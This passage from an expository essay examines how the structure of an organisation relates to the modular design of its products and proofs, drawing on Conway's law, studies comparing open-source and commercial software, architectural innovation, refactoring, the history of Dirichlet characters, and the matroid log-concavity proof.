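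The computer scientist Melvin Conway proposed a version of the hypothesis in 1968. He noted that a group can't start designing a system until someone has provisionally divided it, because nobody would know who should work on what. People then talk mainly within their own teams. Two components seldom work together by chance, so if they do, their designers must have agreed on an interface. Teams that don't talk therefore can't make their components work together. Conway concluded that organisations can only produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations", a claim now known as Conway's law.

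If Conway was right, the provisional division has a lasting effect, even though people make it when they know least about the system. They can begin dividing the work without the right concept, but may then find it harder to adopt a better concept.

A year earlier, the organisation theorist James Thompson had argued in the other direction, from tasks to organisation. He recommended that managers put people whose tasks depend on each other in the same group.

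Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of the hypothesis. In 68 of them, researchers asked whether ties between people matched the dependencies between parts, and in the other 74, whether organisations with such a match performed better. The last column of the table counts findings in favour of mirroring, meaning that a mirrored organisation did well or an unmirrored one did badly. Some studies had more than one finding.

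| Setting | Studies of ties | Match | Partial match | No match | Performance findings in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 of 3 |
| Within a firm | 16 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 12 of 20 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 76% | 6% | 18% | 17 of 35 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0 of 8 |
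| All settings with firms | 50 | 70% | 22% | 8% | 31 of 70 |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 28% | 17% | 56% | 4 of 4 |

Mirroring is clearly common in firms, but the evidence that it helps them is mixed. Unmirrored organisations did well in 13 findings and mirrored ones did badly in six. In the remaining 20, organisations did well with partial mirroring, in which people divide the tasks strictly but learn about more than their own part. For example, a firm that assembles a complex product may employ engineers who understand the components it buys. This goes against strict information hiding. No study found a partially mirrored firm doing badly, though Colfer and Baldwin suspect this is because management scholars like to study successful firms.

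The percentages are only a rough guide. Colfer and Baldwin classified the studies themselves, and Baldwin had helped develop the hypothesis. About half of the studies covered software, computers and other information industries.

Most studies of open collaborative projects, such as open-source software, found no match between the structure of the product and the structure of the organisation. In one project, developers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day. In some programming contests, entrants could copy and modify each other's code, and one researcher described the winning program as the "tangled effort of dozens of people". The contributors worked on a single module without dividing it further. But each of them could read the whole program and quickly test a change, so they could learn from the code what they would otherwise have had to ask each other.

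### Comparing open-source and commercial programs

A better way to test Conway's law is to compare versions of the same product made by two different kinds of organisation. *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) does this with software. Commercial firms usually employ small teams who work in one place, while most volunteers on a large open-source project never meet. If designs resemble the organisations that produce them, the volunteers' programs should be more modular.

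MacCormack and colleagues made a design structure matrix for each program, with a row and a column for every source file. One file depends on another if it uses a function in it. They also counted indirect dependencies. Let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if $i = j$, or if file $i$ depends on file $j$ directly or through a chain of other files, and 0 otherwise. For a program with $N$ files, the propagation cost is

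$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}.$$

This is the average share of the files that a change to one file could affect. We can calculate it for the bulb and lamp too. Before the groups set the rule, a change to any decision could spread to all the others, so the propagation cost was 100%. Afterwards, a change to the rule could affect all five rows, but a change to any other decision could affect only two, so the cost is $(5 + 4 \cdot 2)/25$, or 52%. Both tables have eight crosses, so the cost fell only because the crosses are in different places.

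| Type of program | Open-source program | Propagation cost | Program from a close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (another version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
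| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every pair, by a factor of between two and six. (The paper's abstract gives a factor of up to eight, which doesn't match its table.) In Solaris, a change to one file could affect an average of more than 2,400 others. As with the bulb and lamp, the number of direct dependencies explains little of the difference in propagation cost. Gnumeric had more direct dependencies for its size than StarCalc but less than half the propagation cost.

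Gnumeric's propagation cost is still about twice that of any other open-source program in the table. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes to Gnumeric and four people about 70%. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost was below 1%, the busiest contributor made less than 7% of the changes. Gnumeric therefore resembled a commercial program in both its small core team and its tightly coupled design.

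But the pairs were not perfectly matched. MacCormack and colleagues compared programs of similar type and, in most cases, similar size, but did not check that the programs did exactly the same things. Commercial firms rarely let outsiders read their code, so several of the programs on the right had been released as open source by the time of the study. Open-source projects also often started later, when people understood that kind of program better.

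Software may be less modular than its managers believe. MacCormack and colleagues wrote that the commercial managers they worked with almost always considered their designs highly modular, but that their tidy whiteboard diagrams rarely matched the code. In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak mapped a large sample of software releases. Colfer and Baldwin report that most of these programs had one large core of interdependent files instead of many separate modules, although the core was usually smaller in open-source programs.

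### How firms missed changes between the parts

An organisation whose structure closely matches its product may be in trouble when somebody finds a better way to fit the product's components together. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes knowledge of the components from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how they fit together. Engineers who design ceiling fans, for example, need to understand motors and blades, and also how the motor affects the blades.

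Once a design is well established, the company no longer has to think about architectural knowledge. The motor and blade engineers report to the same supervisor and meet every week. The people designing the controls know to ask about the motor's power and to ignore what it is made of. This saves a lot of time. But if a competitor introduces a portable fan, it still has a motor, blades and controls, while its size and weight change which interactions between them matter. The engineers at the older company keep holding the same meetings and may not realise for some time that they are discussing the wrong things.

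Henderson and Clark tested this account on makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that help to print circuits on silicon wafers. An aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. In the earliest commercial machines, the mask touched the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. In proximity aligners, which appeared in 1973, a small gap separates the mask from the wafer. The light spreads as it crosses the gap, so the pattern is less sharp. Proximity aligners also need a mechanism to set the gap, but otherwise the two types of machine have much the same components.

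Henderson and Clark collected data on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. They identified four waves of innovation that changed how the parts of an aligner fit together without changing the basic ideas behind the parts. In each wave, a new entrant took over as market leader. The established firms had the necessary experience with components, but Henderson and Clark argue that these firms were organised around the way the parts connected in the previous machine.

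Another of their examples shows how hard it can be to notice architectural knowledge. In the 1970s, engineers at a car company used their usual methods to design a bonnet in a new steel that was stronger and could therefore be thinner. The bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. It turned out that the methods worked well for ordinary steel, but nobody quite knew why. The engineers had been relying on a fact about ordinary steel that wasn't in any specification.

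Leadership changed in all four cases, which is striking, but Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect. Clark had already developed the idea while studying cars and ceramics. Their study is therefore good evidence that firms can fail in this way, but weaker evidence of how often they do. Colfer and Baldwin found five studies in which mirrored firms had failed in the same way.

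### Which way does causation run?

A product may match the organisation that builds it because the product's structure shapes the organisation, because the organisation shapes the product, or both. In Henderson and Clark's account, both happen, as firms first organise themselves around a successful design and then have trouble recognising alternatives to it.

The clearest evidence that products shape organisations comes from studies of whole industries. In all seven industry studies of ties that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed, the industry broke up into more specialised firms after somebody introduced a more modular design. IBM's System/360, which Brooks worked on, had this effect on the computer industry because other companies could make parts that followed its design rules.

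The software pairs look like evidence that organisations shape products, but MacCormack and colleagues offer other explanations. The founders of an open-source project may choose a modular design to attract volunteers. Volunteers may also ignore projects that are hard to understand, and the study included only projects that had succeeded. Gnumeric's contributors fell from more than 50 a year to between 10 and 15, and MacCormack and colleagues suggest that its tightly connected code may have driven people away. If so, the code's structure would be a cause of the team's small size as well as a result of it.

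The history of the Mozilla web browser is the best evidence that an organisation need not copy its own structure in its products. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), an earlier study by MacCormack and others, compared Mozilla with Linux and followed a deliberate redesign of Mozilla. When Netscape, the company that made the browser, opened the code to volunteers, they rejected it as too complex. According to Colfer and Baldwin, a team at Netscape then made the code more modular without changing what it did. The engineers changed the product so that they could work with a loose group of volunteers, without the company first becoming such a group itself.

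The match may also depend on how settled the design is. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* examined 100 components and supply relationships at three air-conditioning firms. Firms shared less information with the suppliers of loosely connected components, as the hypothesis predicts, but only if the product's architecture was stable. *Grounding the “mirroring hypothesis”* used a theoretical model and found that perfectly mirrored organisations did well only with products that have many components and low complexity.

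Close-knit teams produced Netscape's redesign and two other successes in Colfer and Baldwin's review, the shared platforms for Black & Decker's power tools and Sony's Walkman. Black & Decker's platform took an intense joint effort by several departments. So a group can find a modular design, which Brooks thought was a job for one person, but in all three cases its members worked together. Colfer and Baldwin explain that people can replace conversation with a design rule only once they understand how two parts affect each other.

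## Interfaces planned in advance and interfaces found by refactoring

Designers can learn how two parts affect each other by studying the problem before building anything, or by building something and then reorganising it. Brooks wanted architects to decide early what users would see. Many programmers now expect to find some of their interfaces by refactoring working code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Mathematicians rarely call it refactoring, but they have been rewriting each other's proofs in this way for centuries.

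### The case for planning

Programmers can work separately only if they know what to expect of each other's modules. Parnas and Clements argued in *A Rational Design Process* (1986) that a list of modules and their responsibilities isn't enough for this. Each module also needs a written specification with just enough information for other programmers to use it. One person or a small team is responsible for the specification but negotiates it with the people who will build the module and those who will use it.

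Planning also avoids late changes. Suppose the specification for an email program's address book allows one address per name, but users will want several. If the designer realizes this before anyone has written code, he or she only has to change a line in the specification. If the need is discovered a year later, the programmers of the email window, the calendar and the backup tool may all have to revise and retest their work.

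Barry Boehm and Victor Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design. For small, noncritical systems, they put the factor at about five. The best-known data behind such figures came from large projects in the 1970s. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing problems later did not consistently take more effort. But these teams all followed the same disciplined process, which may have kept late fixes from taking more work.

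Both sets of figures are also mainly about defects. Correcting a calculation inside one module is very different from changing an interface that 20 modules use, so the figures are weak evidence about how much work a wrongly chosen interface causes. The average effort per change did rise over time on the A-7E flight software, although its designers had planned the interfaces with unusual care.

### The case for refactoring

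Planning requires knowledge that designers often don't have. Parnas and Clements listed seven reasons why nobody designs software in a perfectly rational order. For example, customers don't know exactly what they want, and programmers discover many details only while writing the program, and some of these details invalidate the design. Designers also can't keep all of a problem's details in mind, so they separate it into parts, but they are bound to make mistakes until they have finished separating it.

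Kent Beck, an American programmer, made a similar argument in a passage that Avigad quotes from Martin Fowler's 1999 textbook *Refactoring*, to which Beck contributed. Beck wrote that a program is valuable for what it does today and what it will let people do tomorrow. He knew enough to do today's work but not tomorrow's, and if he worked only for today, he would eventually be unable to continue. He therefore wrote what he needed now and kept improving its structure.

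Suppose three parts of the email program each check whether an address is valid. A programmer can copy the check into a single function, then change the three parts one at a time to call it, running the tests after each change. They might then move the function into the address book. The program does what it did before, but the address book's interface has a new operation that nobody planned.

Small steps like these are safe because a programmer can undo any step that breaks a test. They are harder to take when people outside the team use the interface, because the programmer can't edit their code. Small improvements may also never reach a design that requires many changes at once, although Netscape's redesign of Mozilla shows that a team can deliberately reorganise a large program.

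Agile teams, who deliver software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go, use both approaches. In *How Much Up-Front?*, Waterman, Noble and Allan (2015) present a theory of how these teams decide how much to design early, based on 44 participants. They found no standard amount. Teams planned more when technical risks were high and less when requirements were unstable. Some teams may appear to plan very little because they used an existing framework that had already settled many of the decisions. The study describes what practitioners reported and doesn't measure whose software turned out better.

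Parnas and Clements recommended a compromise, which they called faking a rational design process. Designers should follow the ideal process as closely as they can, and write the documents it would have produced if followed completely. If they later change the design, they should revise the documents as if the new design had been the original. New programmers then have a clear account of the system that leaves out the false starts.

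They compared the ideal process to deriving theorems from axioms in a published proof. But authors tidy up published proofs too. A textbook may begin with a definition that took decades to find, so we have to compare the textbook with earlier versions to find out whether the definition came before the proof.

### What a character is

*The concept of "character" in Dirichlet's theorem on primes* (Avigad and Morris, 2012) did this for a theorem that Dirichlet proved in 1837. The theorem states that if $m$ and $k$ have no common factor greater than 1, the sequence $m, m+k, m+2k, \ldots$ contains infinitely many primes. For $k = 4$, both 1, 5, 9, 13, … and 3, 7, 11, 15, … contain infinitely many primes.

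Dirichlet started from Euler's work. For any $s > 1$,

$$\sum_n \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_q \left(1 - \frac{1}{q^s}\right)^{-1},$$

where $n$ runs over the positive whole numbers and $q$ over the primes. This is true because every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \sum_n \frac{1}{n^s} = \sum_q \frac{1}{q^s} + \text{a bounded amount}.$$

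As $s$ falls towards 1, the left side grows without limit. The sum over the primes therefore does too, so there are infinitely many primes. But this sum combines all the primes, so it doesn't show how many are in each sequence.

Characters let us separate them. By the definition in MathWorld's *Number Theoretic Character*, a character modulo $k$ is a function $\chi$ from the positive whole numbers to the complex numbers such that

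- $\chi(1) = 1$;
- $\chi(n+k) = \chi(n)$;
- $\chi(mn) = \chi(m)\chi(n)$;
- $\chi(n) = 0$ if $n$ and $k$ have a common factor greater than 1.

For $k = 4$, a character $\chi$ takes the value 0 at every even number and the value 1 at 1, 5, 9 and so on. We have $\chi(3)^2 = \chi(9) = \chi(1) = 1$, so $\chi(3)$ is either 1 or −1, and there are exactly two characters modulo 4.

| $n$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
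|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\chi_0(n)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\chi_1(n)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Let $L(s,\chi)$ be the sum of $\chi(n)/n^s$ over all $n$. Since $\chi(mn) = \chi(m)\chi(n)$, Euler's argument works for this sum as well. Let $A$ be the sum of $1/q^s$ over the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and $B$ the same sum over those that leave 3. Then, apart from bounded amounts,

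$$\log L(s,\chi_0) = A + B \quad \text{and} \quad \log L(s,\chi_1) = A - B.$$

Adding the equations gives $2A$, and subtracting them gives $2B$. As $s$ falls towards 1, $L(s,\chi_0)$ grows without limit, but $L(s,\chi_1)$ approaches $1 - \frac13 + \frac15 - \frac17 + \cdots$, which lies between $\frac23$ and 1, so $\log L(s,\chi_1)$ stays bounded. Therefore $A$ and $B$ both grow without limit, and both sequences contain infinitely many primes.

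The same method works for every $k$, but it is usually much harder to show that $L(s,\chi)$ doesn't approach 0. For some characters, Dirichlet needed deep results from another part of number theory.

### Ninety years of rewriting

In *Mathematics and language*, Avigad recalls that he and Morris were surprised to find no notion of a character in Dirichlet's own papers. Dirichlet instead wrote out an expression each time. For $k = 5$, he would have used the fact that 1, 2, 4 and 8, which are powers of 2, leave remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3 when divided by 5, so every nonzero remainder comes from a power $2^\gamma$. If $\omega$ is 1, −1, $i$ or $-i$, the four complex numbers with $\omega^4 = 1$, then $\omega^\gamma$ is the value of a character. He identified each $L$-series by the number $\omega$ used in it, not by a function $\chi$.

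This notation depends on an arbitrary choice. We could use powers of 3 instead of 2, which leave the remainders 1, 3, 4 and 2. The exponent for 2 then changes from 1 to 3, so taking $\omega = i$ gives 2 the value $-i$ rather than $i$. The four characters are the same, but two of them have swapped labels. The theorem doesn't depend on which powers we use, but the reader has to keep track of them throughout the proof. If $k$ isn't prime, there may be several such choices, and Dirichlet wrote $\theta^\alpha \varphi^\beta \omega^\gamma \omega'^{\gamma'} \cdots$ where we write $\chi(n)$.

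*Character and object* traces how mathematicians gradually removed these details. In 1841, Dirichlet named a similar expression $\Omega_n$ and listed four of its properties. In an 1871 footnote to his edition of Dirichlet's lectures, Dedekind introduced the notation $\chi(n)$ and pointed out that $\chi(n)\chi(n') = \chi(nn')$. Readers could now see which property made Euler's argument work. In 1879, Dedekind used characters for class groups, and in 1882 Heinrich Weber defined them for every commutative group.

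The general definition made it possible to prove an important step separately. In the example with $k = 4$, adding the two equations removes $B$ because $\chi_0(3) + \chi_1(3) = 0$. More generally, if $g$ is any element other than 1 in a finite commutative group, the values $\chi(g)$ for all the group's characters add up to 0. To prove this, let $S$ be their sum and choose a character $\psi$ with $\psi(g) \ne 1$. Multiplying every character by $\psi$ only rearranges the list of characters, so $\psi(g)S = S$, which means $S = 0$. The proof doesn't involve primes or exponents. When $k$ isn't prime, Dirichlet had not stated this fact separately, so his readers had to find it inside a longer calculation.

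Mathematicians took longer to treat characters as objects they could sum over or pass to another function. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard numbered the characters arbitrarily and summed over the numbers, which avoided Dirichlet's long lists of exponents but introduced numbers that had no meaning of their own. Charles de la Vallée Poussin summed over the characters directly that year, but with a different summation sign from the one he used for numbers. In 1897, he wrote $Z(s,\chi)$, so that an $L$-series depended on the character itself and needed no separate label. Edmund Landau still numbered the characters in 1909, but by 1927 he was using the modern notation for both the sums and the $L$-series.

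Dirichlet also sorted the $L$-series into three classes according to the roots in his expressions. Dedekind and Hadamard did this even after they had symbols for characters. Today, we sort characters by their values, so we can classify one without knowing how someone wrote it down. One character is 1 wherever it isn't 0, some of the others take only real values, and the rest take at least one value that isn't real.

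### Why it took so long

These changes look obvious now partly because we have a general concept of a function. Avigad and Morris found that for most of the nineteenth century mathematicians used the word "function" almost exclusively for functions on the real or complex numbers. Gauss, for example, used "symbol" or "character", the latter in an older sense, for the function that counts the numbers below $n$ that share no factor with $n$. The earliest uses of "function" that they know of for correspondences between arbitrary collections are both from 1879, in Dedekind's work on class groups and in Frege's logic. So the modern concept of a character depended on the general concept of a function, which mathematicians were still developing.

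Mathematicians also had good reasons for caution. They needed to agree when two expressions stood for the same character, and to be confident that summing over functions wouldn't lead to contradictions. Dirichlet's expressions also showed how to calculate a character's values, which the modern definition doesn't. In *Character and object*, Avigad and Morris defend the long delay as a rational response to these concerns.

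They argue that the benefits of modularity eventually outweighed its drawbacks. The order of the changes fits this explanation well, but they studied only one theorem. Characters are also an easy case, because there are finitely many for each $k$ and mathematicians can describe them all explicitly. Modern proofs are also shorter for reasons other than new notation. The Isabelle proof in *Dirichlet L-Functions and Dirichlet's Theorem* (Eberl, 2017) is relatively short, but it also uses a later and simpler argument to show that the $L$-series don't approach 0.

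Quadratic reciprocity has an even longer history of refactoring. For two different primes $p$ and $q$, the theorem relates whether $p$ has the same remainder as some square when divided by $q$ to whether $q$ has the same remainder as some square when divided by $p$. Gauss published six proofs, and Avigad reports that Franz Lemmermeyer counted 236 published proofs in all. Some are minor variants and others use entirely different ideas, so the number of proofs is a poor measure of the number of new concepts.

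### Specifying an object before constructing it

Mathematicians using proof assistants can combine planning with refactoring. Commelin and Topaz describe a method they call spec-driven development, which they used to lead the liquid tensor experiment. The experiment began when Peter Scholze challenged people to check a proof by him and Dustin Clausen. The proof drew on many fields, and Scholze said he couldn't keep all its objects in his head. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists finished checking it in Lean in July 2022.

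The participants first chose a target, such as a definition or theorem, and wrote down what it had to satisfy. They then split the target into simpler ones and repeated the process. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for any missing proof or construction, so others could use a target before it was complete. They couldn't rely on details of its construction, because there was no construction yet.

One target was Ext, a family of groups that roughly measure how two objects can combine into larger ones. The participants specified what kind of objects Ext takes and what it returns. They also required the first group in the family to match the group of maps between the two objects, and the groups to fit together in certain sequences. Some people could then work on results that used Ext while others constructed it. Contributors could work within their own fields without understanding the whole project.

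Later, the participants needed Ext for sequences of objects, called complexes, and not just for single objects, so they had to change both its construction and its interface. Lean flagged every proof that no longer worked, and proofs that relied only on the stated properties could stay as they were. The participants realized they needed the more general interface only once the project was under way, so planning the first version hadn't removed the need to refactor.

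A specification may also allow too much. The main theorem states that certain Ext groups have only one element, so it would be trivial if Ext always returned the one-element group. Commelin and Topaz therefore collected examples with known answers to check that the formal definitions meant what mathematicians expected. These examples help people recognise a bad definition, but someone still needs to know the right answers.

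The experiment is good evidence that many people can work on a proof while its interfaces are still changing. It is weaker evidence about finding concepts, because Clausen and Scholze already had a proof and Ext was a standard tool. Commelin and Topaz hope the method will bring similar benefits in original research.

### New concepts or tidier versions of old ones?

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that mathematicians can find new concepts, which he called proof-generated concepts, by working on existing proofs. One of his examples starts with Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 claim that, in modern terms, if continuous functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ converge at every point to a function $f$, then $f$ is continuous too.

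The claim is false as we now read it. On the numbers from 0 to 1, let $f_n(x) = x^n$. These functions approach 0 for every $x$ below 1 but are always 1 at $x = 1$, so their limit suddenly jumps. To see what goes wrong, we can compare $f$ at two nearby points:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le |f(x) - f_N(x)| + |f_N(x) - f_N(y)| + |f_N(y) - f(y)|.$$

The middle term is small because $f_N$ is continuous. But to make the other two small, we need a single $N$ that works for $x$ and for every $y$ near it. In the example, $x^n$ falls below 0.01 at $n = 44$ when $x$ is 0.9, but only at $n = 459$ when $x$ is 0.99, and the required $n$ keeps growing as $x$ approaches 1.

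Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that Cauchy's theorem had exceptions, and restricted himself to a kind of series for which he could prove the result. In 1847, Philipp Seidel instead looked for the step in the proof that failed. The missing condition leads to the concept of uniform convergence, where for each $\varepsilon > 0$ one $N$ works for all points. On Lakatos's account, mathematicians found this concept by studying how the proof failed, so they didn't need it before starting the proof. But Karl Weierstrass had already used uniform convergence in 1841, so analysing a failed proof wasn't the only way to reach it.

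Uniform convergence changes which statements are true, so it is clearly more than a tidier version of Cauchy's idea, and introducing it wasn't refactoring in the strict sense. Refactoring keeps the theorem the same, so it is harder to say whether it has produced anything new.

Characters are a mixed case. We can translate the modern proof for remainders modulo $k$ back into Dirichlet's expressions and lose only convenience. To this extent, later mathematicians tidied up something he already had. But nobody could have applied his 1837 proof to class groups as it stood, because its expressions described remainders. Once Dedekind and Weber had characters that didn't depend on those expressions, they could state and prove results that weren't in the original. I therefore count the general definition as a new concept, even though no single step towards it looks large.

 

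Dirichlet's 1837 proof, however, already contained the central trick, which is to give the primes complex weights so that the unwanted ones cancel. Everyone who rewrote the proof could start from it. *Character and object* describes the trick as seeming to come out of nowhere, but its appendix suggests that Dirichlet may have arrived at it through earlier work on roots of 1.

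## Breakthroughs that join separate fields

Dirichlet's theorem is about whole numbers, but Dirichlet proved it with infinite series and complex numbers. A team of experts who knew only about whole numbers could have spent years dividing up the problem without finding the tools he used. Dirichlet had a hint from Euler's work about where to look, but sometimes nobody working on a problem has a reason to look in another field for the concept they need.

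### Counting the colourings of a graph

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. A proper colouring gives the two ends of every edge different colours. If we have $q$ colours for a triangle, we can choose any of them for the first vertex, $q-1$ for the second and $q-2$ for the third. The number of proper colourings is therefore

$$q(q-1)(q-2) = q^3 - 3q^2 + 2q.$$

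Every graph has a polynomial like this, called its chromatic polynomial. The triangle's coefficients, without their signs, are 1, 3 and 2. A sequence is log-concave if $a_i^2 \ge a_{i-1}a_{i+1}$ for each number with a neighbour on both sides, and the triangle's sequence is log-concave because $3^2 \ge 1 \cdot 2$. A log-concave sequence of positive numbers never rises again once it has fallen. Ronald Read conjectured in 1968 that the unsigned coefficients for every graph never rise again after falling, and a few years later Stuart Hoggar conjectured that they are also log-concave, which is a stronger property.

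There is an obvious way to divide the problem. If we remove an edge from a graph, each proper colouring of what remains gives the edge's two ends either different colours or the same colour. In the first case it is also a proper colouring of the original graph. In the second, we can merge the two ends into one vertex. So the polynomial of the original graph is the polynomial with the edge removed minus the polynomial with its ends merged. For a square, removing an edge leaves a path with coefficients 1, 3, 3, 1, and merging its ends leaves a triangle. Without signs, the coefficients add up, with the triangle's shifted one place:

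$$(1, 3, 3, 1) + (0, 1, 3, 2) = (1, 4, 6, 3).$$

If we keep splitting the graph until no edges remain and give each piece to a different person, their combined answers will produce every coefficient but won't prove the conjecture. Huh (2017), in *Combinatorial applications of the Hodge-Riemann relations*, points out that the sum of two log-concave sequences need not be log-concave. For example, $(1, 2, 4)$ and $(4, 2, 1)$ are both log-concave, but their sum, $(5, 4, 5)$, is not. Even if everyone reports that the coefficients for their piece are log-concave, the person combining the reports can't conclude that the coefficients for the whole graph are.

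### Huh's route through geometry

June Huh proved the conjecture about 40 years after Read's by using complex numbers as colours. If the corners of the triangle have colours $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the colouring is proper exactly when

$$(z_1 - z_2)(z_2 - z_3)(z_3 - z_1) \ne 0.$$

These colourings form a geometric region. If we treat colourings that are multiples of each other as the same, we can continuously deform the region into two loops that meet at a point. Dividing the triangle's chromatic polynomial by $q(q-1)$ leaves $q-2$, whose coefficients, ignoring signs, are 1 and 2, matching the one point and two loops. *Milnor numbers of projective hypersurfaces and the chromatic polynomial of graphs* (Huh, 2010) used the same relationship for other graphs.

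Geometers already knew why such numbers might be log-concave. We can see the idea with rectangles, which we add by adding their widths and their heights. Let $A$ be 1 by 4 and $B$ be 2 by 2. Then $sA + tB$ has area

$$(s + 2t)(4s + 2t) = 4s^2 + 10st + 4t^2.$$

The outer coefficients are the areas of $A$ and $B$. Half the middle coefficient is 5, which is called their mixed area, and $5^2 \ge 4 \cdot 4$. For any two convex shapes, the square of the mixed area is at least the product of the areas, and in higher dimensions the corresponding mixed volumes form a log-concave sequence. Huh showed that the numbers from his region satisfy an algebraic version of this inequality. Multiplying back by $q-1$ keeps the sequence log-concave, which proves the conjecture.

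Huh described his approach as following two ideas of the combinatorialist Gian-Carlo Rota, one of which was that such inequalities should come from mixed volumes. But carrying out that idea required results from several areas of geometry that people who count colourings would not normally need.

### An interface without its original implementation

A matroid is a finite set with a rule that makes some of its subsets "independent". The empty set must be independent, and so must every subset of an independent set. If one independent set is smaller than another, we must be able to add some element of the larger set to the smaller one and keep it independent. Hassler Whitney introduced matroids in the 1930s because graphs and vectors both follow these rules. In a graph, a set of edges is independent if it contains no closed loop. A set of vectors is independent if none of them is a combination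 of the others. Matroids are therefore a shared interface for graph theory and linear algebra. Mathematicians soon extended Read's and Hoggar's conjectures to all matroids.

Huh's method works for matroids that come from vectors, which include all those that come from graphs. Baker (2017) explains in *Hodge theory in combinatorics* that other matroids have no geometric space to study. This limit is severe because the proportion of matroids that come from vectors tends to zero as the number of elements grows, as Nelson (2016) proved in *Almost all matroids are non-representable*. Mathematicians also could not assume that the inequality would hold for other matroids. *The polytope of all matroids* (2025) proves that some numerical measures are never negative for matroids that come from vectors but are negative for a matroid that does not.

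In *Hodge Theory for Combinatorial Geometries* (2015), Adiprasito, Huh and Katz nevertheless proved the conjecture for every matroid. They used a ring that Eva Maria Feichtner and Sergey Yuzvinsky had already defined for all matroids. The ring has a variable $x_F$ for each flat $F$ except the empty set and the whole set. A flat is a set whose largest independent subset gets bigger whenever we add a new element to the set. The product $x_F x_G$ is 0 unless one of the flats contains the other. The sum of the variables for all flats containing a given element is the same for every element.

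For a triangle with edges $a$, $b$ and $c$, each edge is a flat by itself, so the last rule gives $x_a = x_b = x_c$. Let $\alpha$ be the sum of the variables whose flats contain $a$, and $\beta$ the sum of the others. Then $\alpha = x_a$ and $\beta = x_b + x_c = 2x_a$. If we count $x_a$ as 1, we get the numbers 1 and 2 again, this time without mentioning a region. For the square, the products $\alpha^2$, $\alpha\beta$ and $\beta^2$ have the values 1, 3 and 3. The inequality we need is

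$$(\alpha\beta)^2 \ge \alpha^2 \cdot \beta^2,$$

which is the rectangle inequality with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in place of the two shapes.

In geometry, inequalities like this follow from three properties called Poincaré duality, the hard Lefschetz theorem and the Hodge–Riemann relations. The first two match the low-degree part of the ring with the high-degree part, and the third controls the signs of certain products. Adiprasito and colleagues proved that the ring of every matroid has all three properties, and the log-concavity conjecture follows from these properties alone. They also proved that the ring comes from a geometric space of the usual kind only if the matroid comes from vectors.

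The three properties thus served as an interface, which can specify what to prove in a new setting without providing the proof. Adiprasito and colleagues supplied a new implementation, and this was the difficult part. They wrote that there was "no reason to expect a working Hodge theory" for the remaining matroids, and they modelled their proof on Peter McMullen's proof for polytopes, which are higher-dimensional versions of polygons and polyhedra. According to Huh's survey, several kinds of object have these properties and the proofs resemble each other, but nobody knows how to deduce one case from another.

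As with Dirichlet's characters, a working proof of a special case came before the interface. Huh and Katz proved the conjecture for all matroids that come from vectors. Adiprasito and colleagues recall that people realised only gradually after that proof that the Hodge–Riemann relations were a vital ingredient.

### Monstrous moonshine

Huh was trying to prove a conjecture that people in combinatorics already cared about. By contrast, monstrous moonshine began with two numbers that nobody had a reason to compare. One comes from the Monster, the largest of the 26 finite simple groups that don't belong to any infinite family. Apart from a trivial case, the smallest space on which the Monster acts by linear maps has 196,883 dimensions. The other comes from the $j$-function, which number theorists had studied since the nineteenth century and which begins

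$$j = \frac{1}{q} + 744 + 196884q + 21493760q^2 + \cdots$$

In 1978, John McKay noticed that $196884 = 196883 + 1$. The number 196884 is a coefficient of the j-function, and 196883 is the dimension of a space on which the Monster group acts. According to the obituary *John Keith Stuart McKay* (2023), John Conway had shown McKay the Monster's number and dismissed his reply as "moonshine". *A short introduction to Monstrous Moonshine* (2019) reports that most people at first thought the equation was a coincidence. John Thompson then found that the next coefficient, 21493760, equals $1 + 196883 + 21296876$, where 21296876 is the dimension of another space on which the Monster acts.

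Conway and Simon Norton turned such observations into a precise conjecture, which Richard Borcherds later proved. His proof depends on an infinite-dimensional object that Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman had constructed. Gannon, in *Monstrous Moonshine*, explains that the object's symmetries form the Monster, and that the dimensions of its successive layers are the coefficients of $j$, apart from the constant term 744. In this case, mathematicians found the link first, and it led them to construct the shared interface.

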